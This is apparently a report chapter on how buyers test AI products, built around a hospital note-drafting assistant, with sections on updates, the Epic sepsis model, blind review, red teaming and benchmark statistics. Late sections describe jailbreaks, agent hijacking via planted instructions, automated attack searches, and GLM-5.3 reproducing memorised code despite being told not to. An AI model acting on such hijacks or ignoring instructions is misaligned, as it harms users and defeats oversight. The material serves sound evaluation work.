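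Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. They estimate that an endpoint at the hosting company Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, and one at Chutes about 0.8 times. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so an alarm is a reason for the buyer to run fuller tests and question the vendor. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter marketplace provided them.

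The hospital group can't use this method on the assistant because the group has no direct access to the language model. It could ask the vendor to run the checks and share any alarms. It can also keep a few dozen recordings of invented consultations, play them to the assistant at intervals and compare the new drafts with the old ones. This would catch large changes anywhere in the product, including the speech recogniser, but miss small ones.

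### Updates, reset settings and retired versions

Companies that sell access to models typically offer fixed versions, and the hospital group should ask its vendor to use one instead of a name that always points to the newest model. Other parts of the product can still change. In Appendix I of its guide, the Council warns that major vendors sometimes reset customers' settings to the defaults during an update. Suppose the group had set the assistant to delete recordings after 30 days and never to share doctors' corrections. An update could undo both settings without changing the draft notes, so testing the notes would not detect the problem.

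The Council regards checking the settings after every update as "non-negotiable". Its advice on updates amounts to these steps:

1. Read the vendor's release notes and the results of its own tests.
2. Install the update on a test copy of the product, if there is one.
3. Compare the settings with a saved record, especially those for security, privacy and model performance.
4. Test the product's functions, security and output, and its connections to other systems.
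5. Get approval from the business owner and IT, then install the update for staff.
6. Check the critical settings again immediately and watch for unexpected behaviour.

For simple, low-risk products, the Council accepts that a buyer may rely on the vendor's tests and do little or no testing of its own. It recommends a test copy for critical systems but acknowledges the cost. It also expects a delay between an update and staff restoring the right settings, and wants buyers to plan for it. After an update, the hospital group could stop recording consultations until someone has checked the settings. A script that compares the settings automatically would shorten the delay.

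These steps depend on knowing that an update is coming. The Council suggests at least 72 hours' notice of urgent security patches, compared with the 30 days' contractual notice of ordinary updates. It calls silent updates an unacceptable risk in regulated settings. If an update causes trouble and the buyer returns to the previous version, the Council advises a shortened round of tests because the surrounding systems may have changed in the meantime.

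The Council wants 12 to 18 months' notice before a product is retired, but a vendor that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise that. The Council warns that a replacement may not perform equally well, so the hospital group should test the replacement while the old model still works. It can run the same recordings through both and ask doctors to compare the drafts without telling them which model produced each one.

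### Events that should void an approval

The Council lists reasons to revalidate a model, including updates, retraining, new kinds of attack and problems with clinical performance. It doesn't list events that end a buyer's approval, so the buyer has to write those into the approval itself. A reasonable rule is that approval ends when a change makes the reviewers' evidence out of date. A fault that staff can correct should only suspend approval. The table applies this rule to the assistant.

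| Event | Effect on the approval | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes or retrains the language model or speech recogniser | Void | New tests of the whole product |
| The assistant gains a new power, such as suggesting doses | Void for the updated product | A new impact grade and review |
| The vendor starts sending recordings to another company, or claims the right to train on them | Void | A new review of data handling and the contract |
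| The vendor turns out to have misstated which model it uses | Void | A new review of the vendor as well as the product |
| A department wants to use the assistant for patients or languages outside the approval | Unchanged for existing uses; the new use has no approval | An evaluation of the new use |
| An update resets a privacy or security setting | Suspended | Correct settings, and a check of what happened in the meantime |
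| Drafts change noticeably and the vendor can't explain why | Suspended | An explanation and satisfactory test results |
| A draft contributes to serious harm, or errors exceed the agreed limit | Suspended | An investigation, a correction and new tests |
| A security patch leaves the model, its instructions and the settings alone | Unchanged | Not applicable, but staff still check the settings |

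If the vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model, the hospital group can test it and sign a new approval before the old one ends, so doctors can keep using the assistant. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, doctors should go back to templates or typing until the group has tested the new one.

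## How do experts test a product in the setting where it will be used?

Experts use local validation, which tests a product with the buyer's own data and users. For the note-drafting assistant, this takes five steps. Doctors and nurses first decide which errors would cause harm and how many they could accept. Staff then gather test cases from the group's own clinics, and clinicians judge the notes without knowing whether a person or the assistant wrote them. Next, the assistant runs hidden in the background during normal work. Finally, a few doctors use it, with a rule for when to stop.

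A vendor's test results can be honest and still not predict how well a product will work in a particular hospital. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that a product may perform differently than it did in the vendor's demonstrations because data quality and working habits vary. A widely used sepsis model shows how much this can matter.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in hospital have it, and doctors find it hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of patient-record software, offered its customers a model that updated each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

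Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They went back through 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. The researchers' counts give this breakdown:

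| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that a model catches, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alert, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. Even at that specificity, false alarms greatly outnumber true ones because so few patients have sepsis.

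In 1,000 stays, about 70 patients (7%) would have sepsis. The model would catch 33% of them, or about 23. It would also raise a false alarm for 17% of the other 930, or about 158. That makes 181 alerts, of which 23, or 13%, are true. The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= 0.0231 ÷ (0.0231 + 0.1581) ≈ 0.13

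By Michigan's exact counts, 12% of alerts were true, because slightly under 7% of stays involved sepsis. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If 30% of patients had sepsis, 45% of alerts would be true at the same sensitivity and specificity. A hospital needs to know how common sepsis is among its patients to work out how many false alarms its nurses will face.

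Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUCs in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

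Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This reasonably answers the complaint about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and would not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic also told reporters that a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina had linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

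Both sides cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time, and had set off an alert. The researchers considered 183 out of 2,552 a poor result, while Epic saw 183 people whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Finding them took 6,971 alerts, or about 38 per patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many nurses are free to respond and how soon they start ignoring alerts, which each hospital has to find out for itself.

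In tests at other hospitals, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that this version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

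Epic released a new version in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on this version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and a hospital can adjust the model using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. For each health system, they calculated the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

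| Health system | AUC | Threshold for catching 60% | Alerts that were true | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs were broadly consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the right threshold varied so much between sites that Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases using Emory's. The last column matters because the researchers left out some patients with sepsis. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so they excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching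 about 42% of all cases.

Staff would still have had to review 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The researchers did not measure whether the model saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Deciding which errors matter

Much of the sepsis dispute was about definitions, so the hospital group should agree on what counts as a harmful error before it looks at any of the assistant's drafts. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists should do this together because they rely on different parts of a note. Their list might include these errors:

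| Error in the draft | How a clinician would notice | Why a general test might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A penicillin allergy is missing | She looks for allergies before prescribing | The rest of the note closely matches the model answer |
| A chest examination appears as "normal", but nobody did one | She hears no examination in the recording | The sentence is typical of such notes |
| A drug the patient has stopped appears as current | The patient said he "came off it" in May | The drug's name and dose are correct |
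| A treatment the doctor considered and rejected appears as the plan | It contradicts what she told the patient | Someone did say every word of it |

The group then sets a limit for each type of error, since the Council wants buyers to set success criteria when they plan the installation. It might accept minor omissions in one draft out of ten, but allow errors that could change treatment in no more than one out of 200. Before the group sets these limits, someone should check how often doctors' own typed notes contain the same errors. If typed notes leave out 2% of relevant allergies, a limit of zero would rule out an assistant that was better than current practice.

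### Choosing the cases

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive accuracy in healthcare AI to differences between the patients in the tests and the patients in the clinic. The hospital group therefore needs to test with consultations from its own clinics. It has plenty of old notes but probably no recordings, and an old note can't show what the doctor forgot to write down. Staff can ask patients for permission to record new consultations. For rare situations, they can write scripts based on old records, with the identifying details changed, and act them out.

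The group might collect 200 consultations. Staff could choose 120 at random from ordinary clinics to estimate the everyday error rate. The other 80 could be difficult cases, such as a patient who takes ten medicines, a parent who speaks for a child, or a conversation through an interpreter. Reviewers should report the two sets separately, since combining them would make the everyday error rate look higher than it is.

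The difficult set is also necessary because serious problems can be rare. If one patient in ten has a drug allergy, the random set will contain only about 12 such patients, and 12 correct drafts would be weak evidence that omissions are uncommon. Staff should add more patients with allergies to the difficult set and withhold all the recordings from the vendor until the test ends.

A product can perform well on average but poorly for some patients. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a framework for testing purchased software that reads scans, recommends checking whether results differ meaningfully between groups of patients, such as those of different ages or ethnicities. For the assistant, this check should also cover accent and first language.

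### Judging the notes blind

Reviewers compare two notes of the same consultation, one typed by the doctor and one drafted by the assistant. Staff put both into the same layout and shuffle the order so that reviewers don't know which is which. The reviewers listen to the recording first, because they can't tell from a note alone what it leaves out. They then mark each error and grade the harm it could do. Two clinicians mark every pair separately and a third settles their disagreements, which are normal even among experienced doctors.

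Without blinding, a doctor who dislikes the assistant might excuse an omission in a colleague's note that she would mark as an error in the assistant's draft. A doctor who likes it might do the opposite. Even with blinding, the assistant's style may reveal which notes it wrote, so reviewers should also guess who or what wrote each one. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the group should be more cautious about small differences in the scores.

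Reviewers should count omissions and inventions separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management*, a systematic review, describes a 2025 study by Small and colleagues in which AI-written summaries needed fewer edits and were more complete, but were also more likely to contain invented information. A single quality score could hide that trade-off. A doctor can often fill a gap by asking the patient again, but may have no reason to question a record of an examination that never took place.

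### Running the product silently

In a silent trial, the assistant listens to real consultations and drafts notes that the treating doctors never see. The doctors write their own notes as usual, and reviewers compare the two. Patients still have to consent to the recording. The trial exposes the assistant to problems that nobody thought to include in the 200 cases, such as two people talking at once or a link to the medication list that fails when the clinic is busy.

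Hiding the drafts also keeps the comparison fair, because people change what they do once they see a product's output. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the new sepsis model, an alert could prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The alerts could therefore have made the model's predictions look more accurate than they were. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version, which makes a large distortion less likely.

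The same thing could happen with the assistant. A doctor who reads a draft before writing her own note may copy its omissions, and the two notes will then agree. The hospital group should run the silent trial early, before its clinics depend on the assistant.

Reviewers won't have time to check every silent draft. They could read 50 chosen at random each week, plus every draft for a patient with a recorded allergy. They also need a quick way to contact the treating doctor, because a silent draft will sometimes include an allergy that is missing from the doctor's own note.

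### A limited trial with a stopping rule

A silent trial can't show whether doctors will correct the drafts, so the next step is to let a few doctors use the assistant. The group might choose 12 doctors in two outpatient clinics, including some who didn't want the assistant, to use it for six weeks. Reviewers compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings and measure how long doctors spend checking each draft. If checking takes as long as typing did, the assistant hasn't solved the problem it was bought for, even if its notes are accurate.

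The group writes the stopping rule before the trial starts. The group could stop the trial at once if an error in a signed note leads to the wrong treatment. It could also stop if reviewers find more than two serious errors in the first 100 signed notes, or if doctors sign a tenth of their drafts too quickly to have read them. These numbers are examples, and the right ones depend on how often doctors' typed notes contain errors.

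Someone other than the business owner should have the power to stop the trial, and doctors need to know what to do if that happens. The Council calls for a rollback plan, which here could simply mean keeping the old templates available. If the trial finishes without being stopped, the group can extend the assistant to similar clinics, but a clinic with very different patients should begin with its own silent trial.

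### Red teaming the whole product

The steps so far test for errors in ordinary use. Red teaming adds deliberate attempts to make the product misbehave. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team says it imitates real attacks on finished products, which it considers a different task from running safety benchmarks on a model.

One lesson is to start with what a product can do and where people will use it. The same language model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records, and a failure with the records could do far more damage. Testers of the assistant might start with two harms, a leaked psychiatric consultation and a changed dose, then look for anything in the product that could cause them. In one of Microsoft's cases, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component.

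Microsoft's team uses software to try more variations than people could by hand, but the team relies on people to decide which risks are worth pursuing and to judge specialised results. A language model may be able to recognise hate speech in an answer, but it is less dependable on medical content. People also notice harms that depend on language and culture, which tests written in English can miss. Some tests also need emotional judgement, as when the team examined how a chatbot responded to users in distress.

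The hospital group could apply this by having a nurse play a patient who mentions thoughts of self-harm while talking about something else. A psychiatrist would then judge whether the draft records the remark accurately and prominently enough for the next doctor to notice. The psychiatrist should plan the exercise with a security specialist, who would also check who can open the recordings. They should work on a test copy with invented patients and write down what they tried so that staff can repeat the tests after an update.

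Microsoft's account comes from specialists testing their employer's products, and a hospital's team will have less skill and less access. The account is a record of experience with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many problems other methods would have found. Microsoft's team acknowledges that many people doubt how well current red teaming works.

### How many hospitals test what they buy

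In early 2025, *Health Affairs* published the first national study of local testing, by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues. They found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, which estimate risks such as sepsis. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, as Healthcare Dive reported.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that look much better. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least some of them for accuracy, and 74% had done so for bias. The difference seems to come mainly from how the researchers counted. In 2023, 63% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, very close to what Nong's team found. By 2024, those shares had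 risen to 71% and 57%.

Hospitals with fewer resources test less. The table shows 2024 rates, apparently for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are small and mostly remote.

| Type of hospital | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
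| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Part of the gap may reflect the survey question, which counted tests on data from either the hospital or its health system. If a system tests a model once, all its members can therefore report having tested it. A single central test saves effort but can miss differences between the members.

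Nong's team also found that local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had developed their own models. Yet hospitals that buy their models need these tests more. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the researchers suggested that hospitals may skip testing because it costs too much, they lack technical staff, they underestimate the harm, they have no incentive to test, or they believe nobody requires it.

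The true rates could be lower than these surveys suggest. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half responded in 2024, and 15% of those with predictive models didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy. The survey also didn't cover how good the tests were, so a quick look at 20 old cases could count the same as a silent trial.

These figures cover predictive models, so they don't show how many hospitals test assistants that draft notes. Such assistants have spread quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 73% of hospitals used AI to document consultations in 2025. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their records vendor. The researchers warn that such rapid adoption makes it hard to establish good practices and effective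 governance.

A small independent hospital may not be able to afford 200 recordings and two reviewers for each note. It could borrow test scripts and a scoring sheet from a larger hospital, add 30 consultations of its own, and have one doctor from another clinic judge the notes. A test this small would miss rare errors, so the hospital should begin with fewer users and check more of their signed notes.

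## How does automated evaluation work, and what can it establish?

Automated evaluation uses software to estimate how often a model or product fails. A clinician may need ten minutes to listen to a consultation and check the draft note against it, so a trial that relies on clinicians can cover a few hundred drafts at most. Software can score several thousand overnight. The resulting failure rate applies only to cases like those in the test and includes only failures the software can detect.

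### From test case to summary figure

The table shows the parts of an automated evaluation, using the note-drafting assistant as the example.

| Part | In a test of the assistant | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,000 transcripts, each with a list of facts the note must contain | The transcripts are tidier than real conversations |
| Harness | Software that sends each transcript with the vendor's instructions and saves the draft | A length limit cuts off the end of long drafts |
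| Model under test | The exact version and settings that doctors will use | The vendor supplies a newer version for the test |
| Scorer | A program that looks for each listed fact in the draft | It treats "no penicillin allergy" as a mention of the allergy |
| Summary figure | The share of drafts with a serious omission | A good average hides poor results for patients who use an interpreter |

The harness, meaning the prompts, limits and software used to run a test, can change a score by several points, but buyers tend to ask about the test cases and overlook it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing body, CAISI, gives an example. For mathematics problems, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, with instructions for laying out answers. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. The harness also limits how much text a model may process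 before it has to stop. CAISI thinks differences in these limits, in instructions and in supporting software probably explain why its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

Even one evaluator's scores for the same model can differ. In early July 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on software. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. A change in settings could explain the gap. A buyer who sees two vendors' models score a few points apart should therefore find out whether both scores came from the same harness.

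Evaluators can check a harness by reproducing someone else's published result. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to rule out configuration errors. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warns that results might differ on Z.ai's interface or another company's hosting service.

### Three ways to score an answer

An exact check compares the output with a fixed answer or runs a program to see whether it works. The answers in one of CAISI's mathematics tests are whole numbers between 0 and 999, so software can mark them without judgement. In PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, a model rewrites a program in another language, and the scorer runs hidden tests on the new version. The hospital group could use an exact check to test whether the dose in a draft's medication field is 15 mg.

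Exact checks are easy to run and audit, but someone has to know the right answer in advance, and the checks don't measure how the model reached its answer. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* describes tests by the security company Irregular in which Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. A scorer that checked only the final code would have marked those answers correct.

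A classifier is a program, often a small model, that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. The hospital group could train one on several thousand old drafts that doctors had marked "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier would then sort new drafts quickly and always give the same text the same label. But doctors would have to label the examples first, and the classifier might miss a kind of error that didn't appear in those examples.

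A model judge can assess free text without that training. It receives the transcript, the draft and written marking instructions, and returns a verdict. Narrow instructions make the verdict easier to check. For example, they might require the judge to list every allergy in the transcript, state whose allergy it is, and quote the line of the draft that records it. A doctor can then check a disputed verdict in seconds. A broad question such as "Is this a good note?" leaves the judge to decide what "good" means.

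CAISI used model judges to decide whether models had fully complied with malicious requests. It also counted relevant details in each response, because a model can agree to help and then supply nothing useful. With GLM-5.2, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) often reduced the amount of detail, which a compliance score alone would not have shown. CAISI's biology test measured compliance and detail but not whether the answers were accurate.

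### Software that writes its own tests

Automated auditing agents use a language model to write the test conversation as it goes along, so they can ask follow-up questions that a fixed test case can't include. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. The tester writes a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model plays the user, invents the replies of any tools the tested model tries to use, and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach. A judge model reads the finished conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception, and people read the conversations with the worst scores.

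The hospital group could prompt an auditor model to play a patient who reports a penicillin reaction and later remembers that it was his brother's. Across a hundred conversations, the auditor might make the correction early, late, jokingly or in the middle of a sentence about something else. If 12 of the resulting drafts were wrong, the group could show the vendor those 12 examples. But it couldn't assume a 12% failure rate in ordinary clinics, because the conversations were designed to provoke errors.

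An automated search can find attacks that a fixed list misses, as CAISI's work on hijacking shows. An AI agent is hijacked when it reads text planted by an attacker, such as in an email or document, and follows it as an instruction. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. The search covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, so the ranking could change with others. The note-drafting assistant also reads text written by other people, and a vendor's claim that it resisted "all known attacks" would not cover new attacks tailored to it.

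### How many clean results are enough?

Suppose the assistant drafts notes from 60 transcripts and the scorer finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean drafts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

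p ≈ 3/n

The upper bound on the rate of bad drafts is 5% after 60 clean drafts and 0.1% after 3,000. If the hospital group's doctors use the assistant for 400 notes a day, a 5% rate would mean 20 bad drafts a day, and a 0.1% rate would mean about two a week.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If staff made the 60 transcripts by rewording six consultations, the test provides much less evidence than 60 independent cases would. The bound also applies only to cases like those sampled, so 3,000 transcripts from adult clinics are no evidence about paediatrics. Finally, the formula assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If it catches 80% of them, the bound rises to about 3/(0.8n), or 6% after 60 drafts with no detected failures.

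When a test finds some failures, as most do, the buyer needs a margin of error. For a score p on n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 computer-security challenges. The formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points, the same figure CAISI published, so the true score is probably between about 34% and 45%.

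The same arithmetic helps in comparing products. The standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% on the same challenges, with a standard error of 3.0. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is 9.1 points with a standard error of 4.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat GLM-5.2 by 2.1 points, but the standard error of that gap is 7, so it is not a sound basis for choosing between them.

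### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Like the sepsis model, a model judge has a sensitivity (here, the share of bad drafts it flags) and a specificity (the share of good drafts it passes). The flagged drafts are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

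Suppose the judge flags 4% of drafts and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The estimated share of bad drafts is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.6%. In 1,000 drafts, about 26 would be bad. The judge would flag 21 of those and miss five. It would also flag 19 good drafts, so nearly half its flags would be wrong.

The formula depends on measurements of the judge's accuracy, and when failures are rare, small errors in those measurements can change the result a lot. If specificity is 0.97 instead of 0.98, the estimated failure rate falls from 2.6% to 1.3%, and if it is 0.99, the estimate rises to 3.8%. Suppose clinicians read 200 good drafts and find that the judge wrongly flagged four. The measured specificity is 0.98, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.95 to above 0.99, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from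 zero to about 4%. The formula can also give a negative rate, which happens when the judge flags fewer drafts than its estimated false-alarm rate would produce.

A more dependable method is for clinicians to read every flagged draft. If they confirm that 21 of the 40 are bad, the group can divide 21 by the sensitivity of 0.80 to estimate that there are about 26 bad drafts in total, without knowing the specificity. To measure sensitivity, staff need drafts they know are bad. They can create these by planting errors in good drafts, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

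### Six models and Nigerian bank messages

In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment companies to install automated systems against money laundering and fraud, but did not specify how to test the AI before buying it. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, built a test that a Nigerian financial technology company could use. They chose six models that such a company could realistically buy, from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

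The first task was to sort 150 messages into "safe", "suspicious" and "scam". The researchers wrote the 66 safe messages in the style of real alerts from Nigerian banks and payment apps. A Nigerian fintech security specialist reviewed the lead researcher's labels, which led to 24 corrections. Some genuine bank alerts look odd to people who don't receive them, so without the specialist the answer key could have contained errors.

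The second task used 160 prompts that asked the models to write fraudulent material, such as a script for persuading a phone company to hand over someone's number. Some prompts asked directly, while others claimed to be for education, fiction or an internal test. Each model did both tasks without standing instructions, then with general safety instructions, and finally with instructions that named Nigerian institutions and described local fraud. The table shows how often the models produced usable fraudulent material.

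| Model | No instructions | General safety instructions | Nigerian instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 55% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 99% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 86% | 58% |

Uduimoh and colleagues describe Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini as having strong reputations for safety. General safety instructions stopped both models from writing most of the fraudulent material. But without instructions, Mistral Small called 85% of the legitimate messages suspicious or fraudulent, and GPT-4o mini called 82% of them so. The general instructions lowered these rates to 45% and 39%. With the Nigerian instructions, both models wrongly flagged 48%. A bank using either model would have sent customers many false warnings about their own accounts.

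Llama had the lowest false-alarm rate under the Nigerian instructions, at 6%, but missed about a quarter of the scams. Grok flagged 9% of legitimate messages and missed 3% of scams. There were only 66 legitimate messages, so Llama had four false alarms and Grok had six, a difference too small to show which model has the lower false-alarm rate. The 3/n rule also applies to Grok's zero in the table. After 160 clean responses, its true rate on similar prompts could be almost 2%, or higher because many of the prompts resemble one another.

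The researchers argue that generic safety benchmarks would have missed these failures. Of the four they examined, only HarmBench covers fraud, and it has no Nigerian content and doesn't test whether models recognise genuine messages. This is a sound reason to distrust such benchmarks for this job, but the researchers did not run them on the same six models, so they have not shown that a model's generic score fails to predict its local score.

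Running all six models cost less than $2.50 in API fees for 5,580 responses, excluding labour. Software could score the message-sorting task exactly, but one person read and scored all 2,880 responses to the fraud prompts, which would take 24 hours at 30 seconds each. Nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed with those scores. The researchers also invented the messages instead of collecting them from customers, and wrote them only in English, although Nigerian scammers also use Pidgin. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so a company buying now can reuse the method but not the rankings.

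### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Buyers of Chinese models often have little safety evidence from the developer. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research company SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases from nine leading Chinese developers and could match a published safety result to only 31. Nine of those results were available by launch. The developers may have run other tests privately, but buyers can't use unpublished results.

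CAISI's first evaluation of such models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reported that the best US model solved 20–80% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gaps in science and mathematics were small. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models, according to NIST (2025). Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions.

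In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading US models. DeepSeek V4 Pro became the most capable Chinese model in the spring of 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI therefore concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier.

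CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts the difference into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

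In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
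| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive (security challenges) | 32% | 39% | 48% | 71% |

A buyer who saw only the first two rows would think the four models were nearly equal, because those tests have become too easy to show the differences between them.

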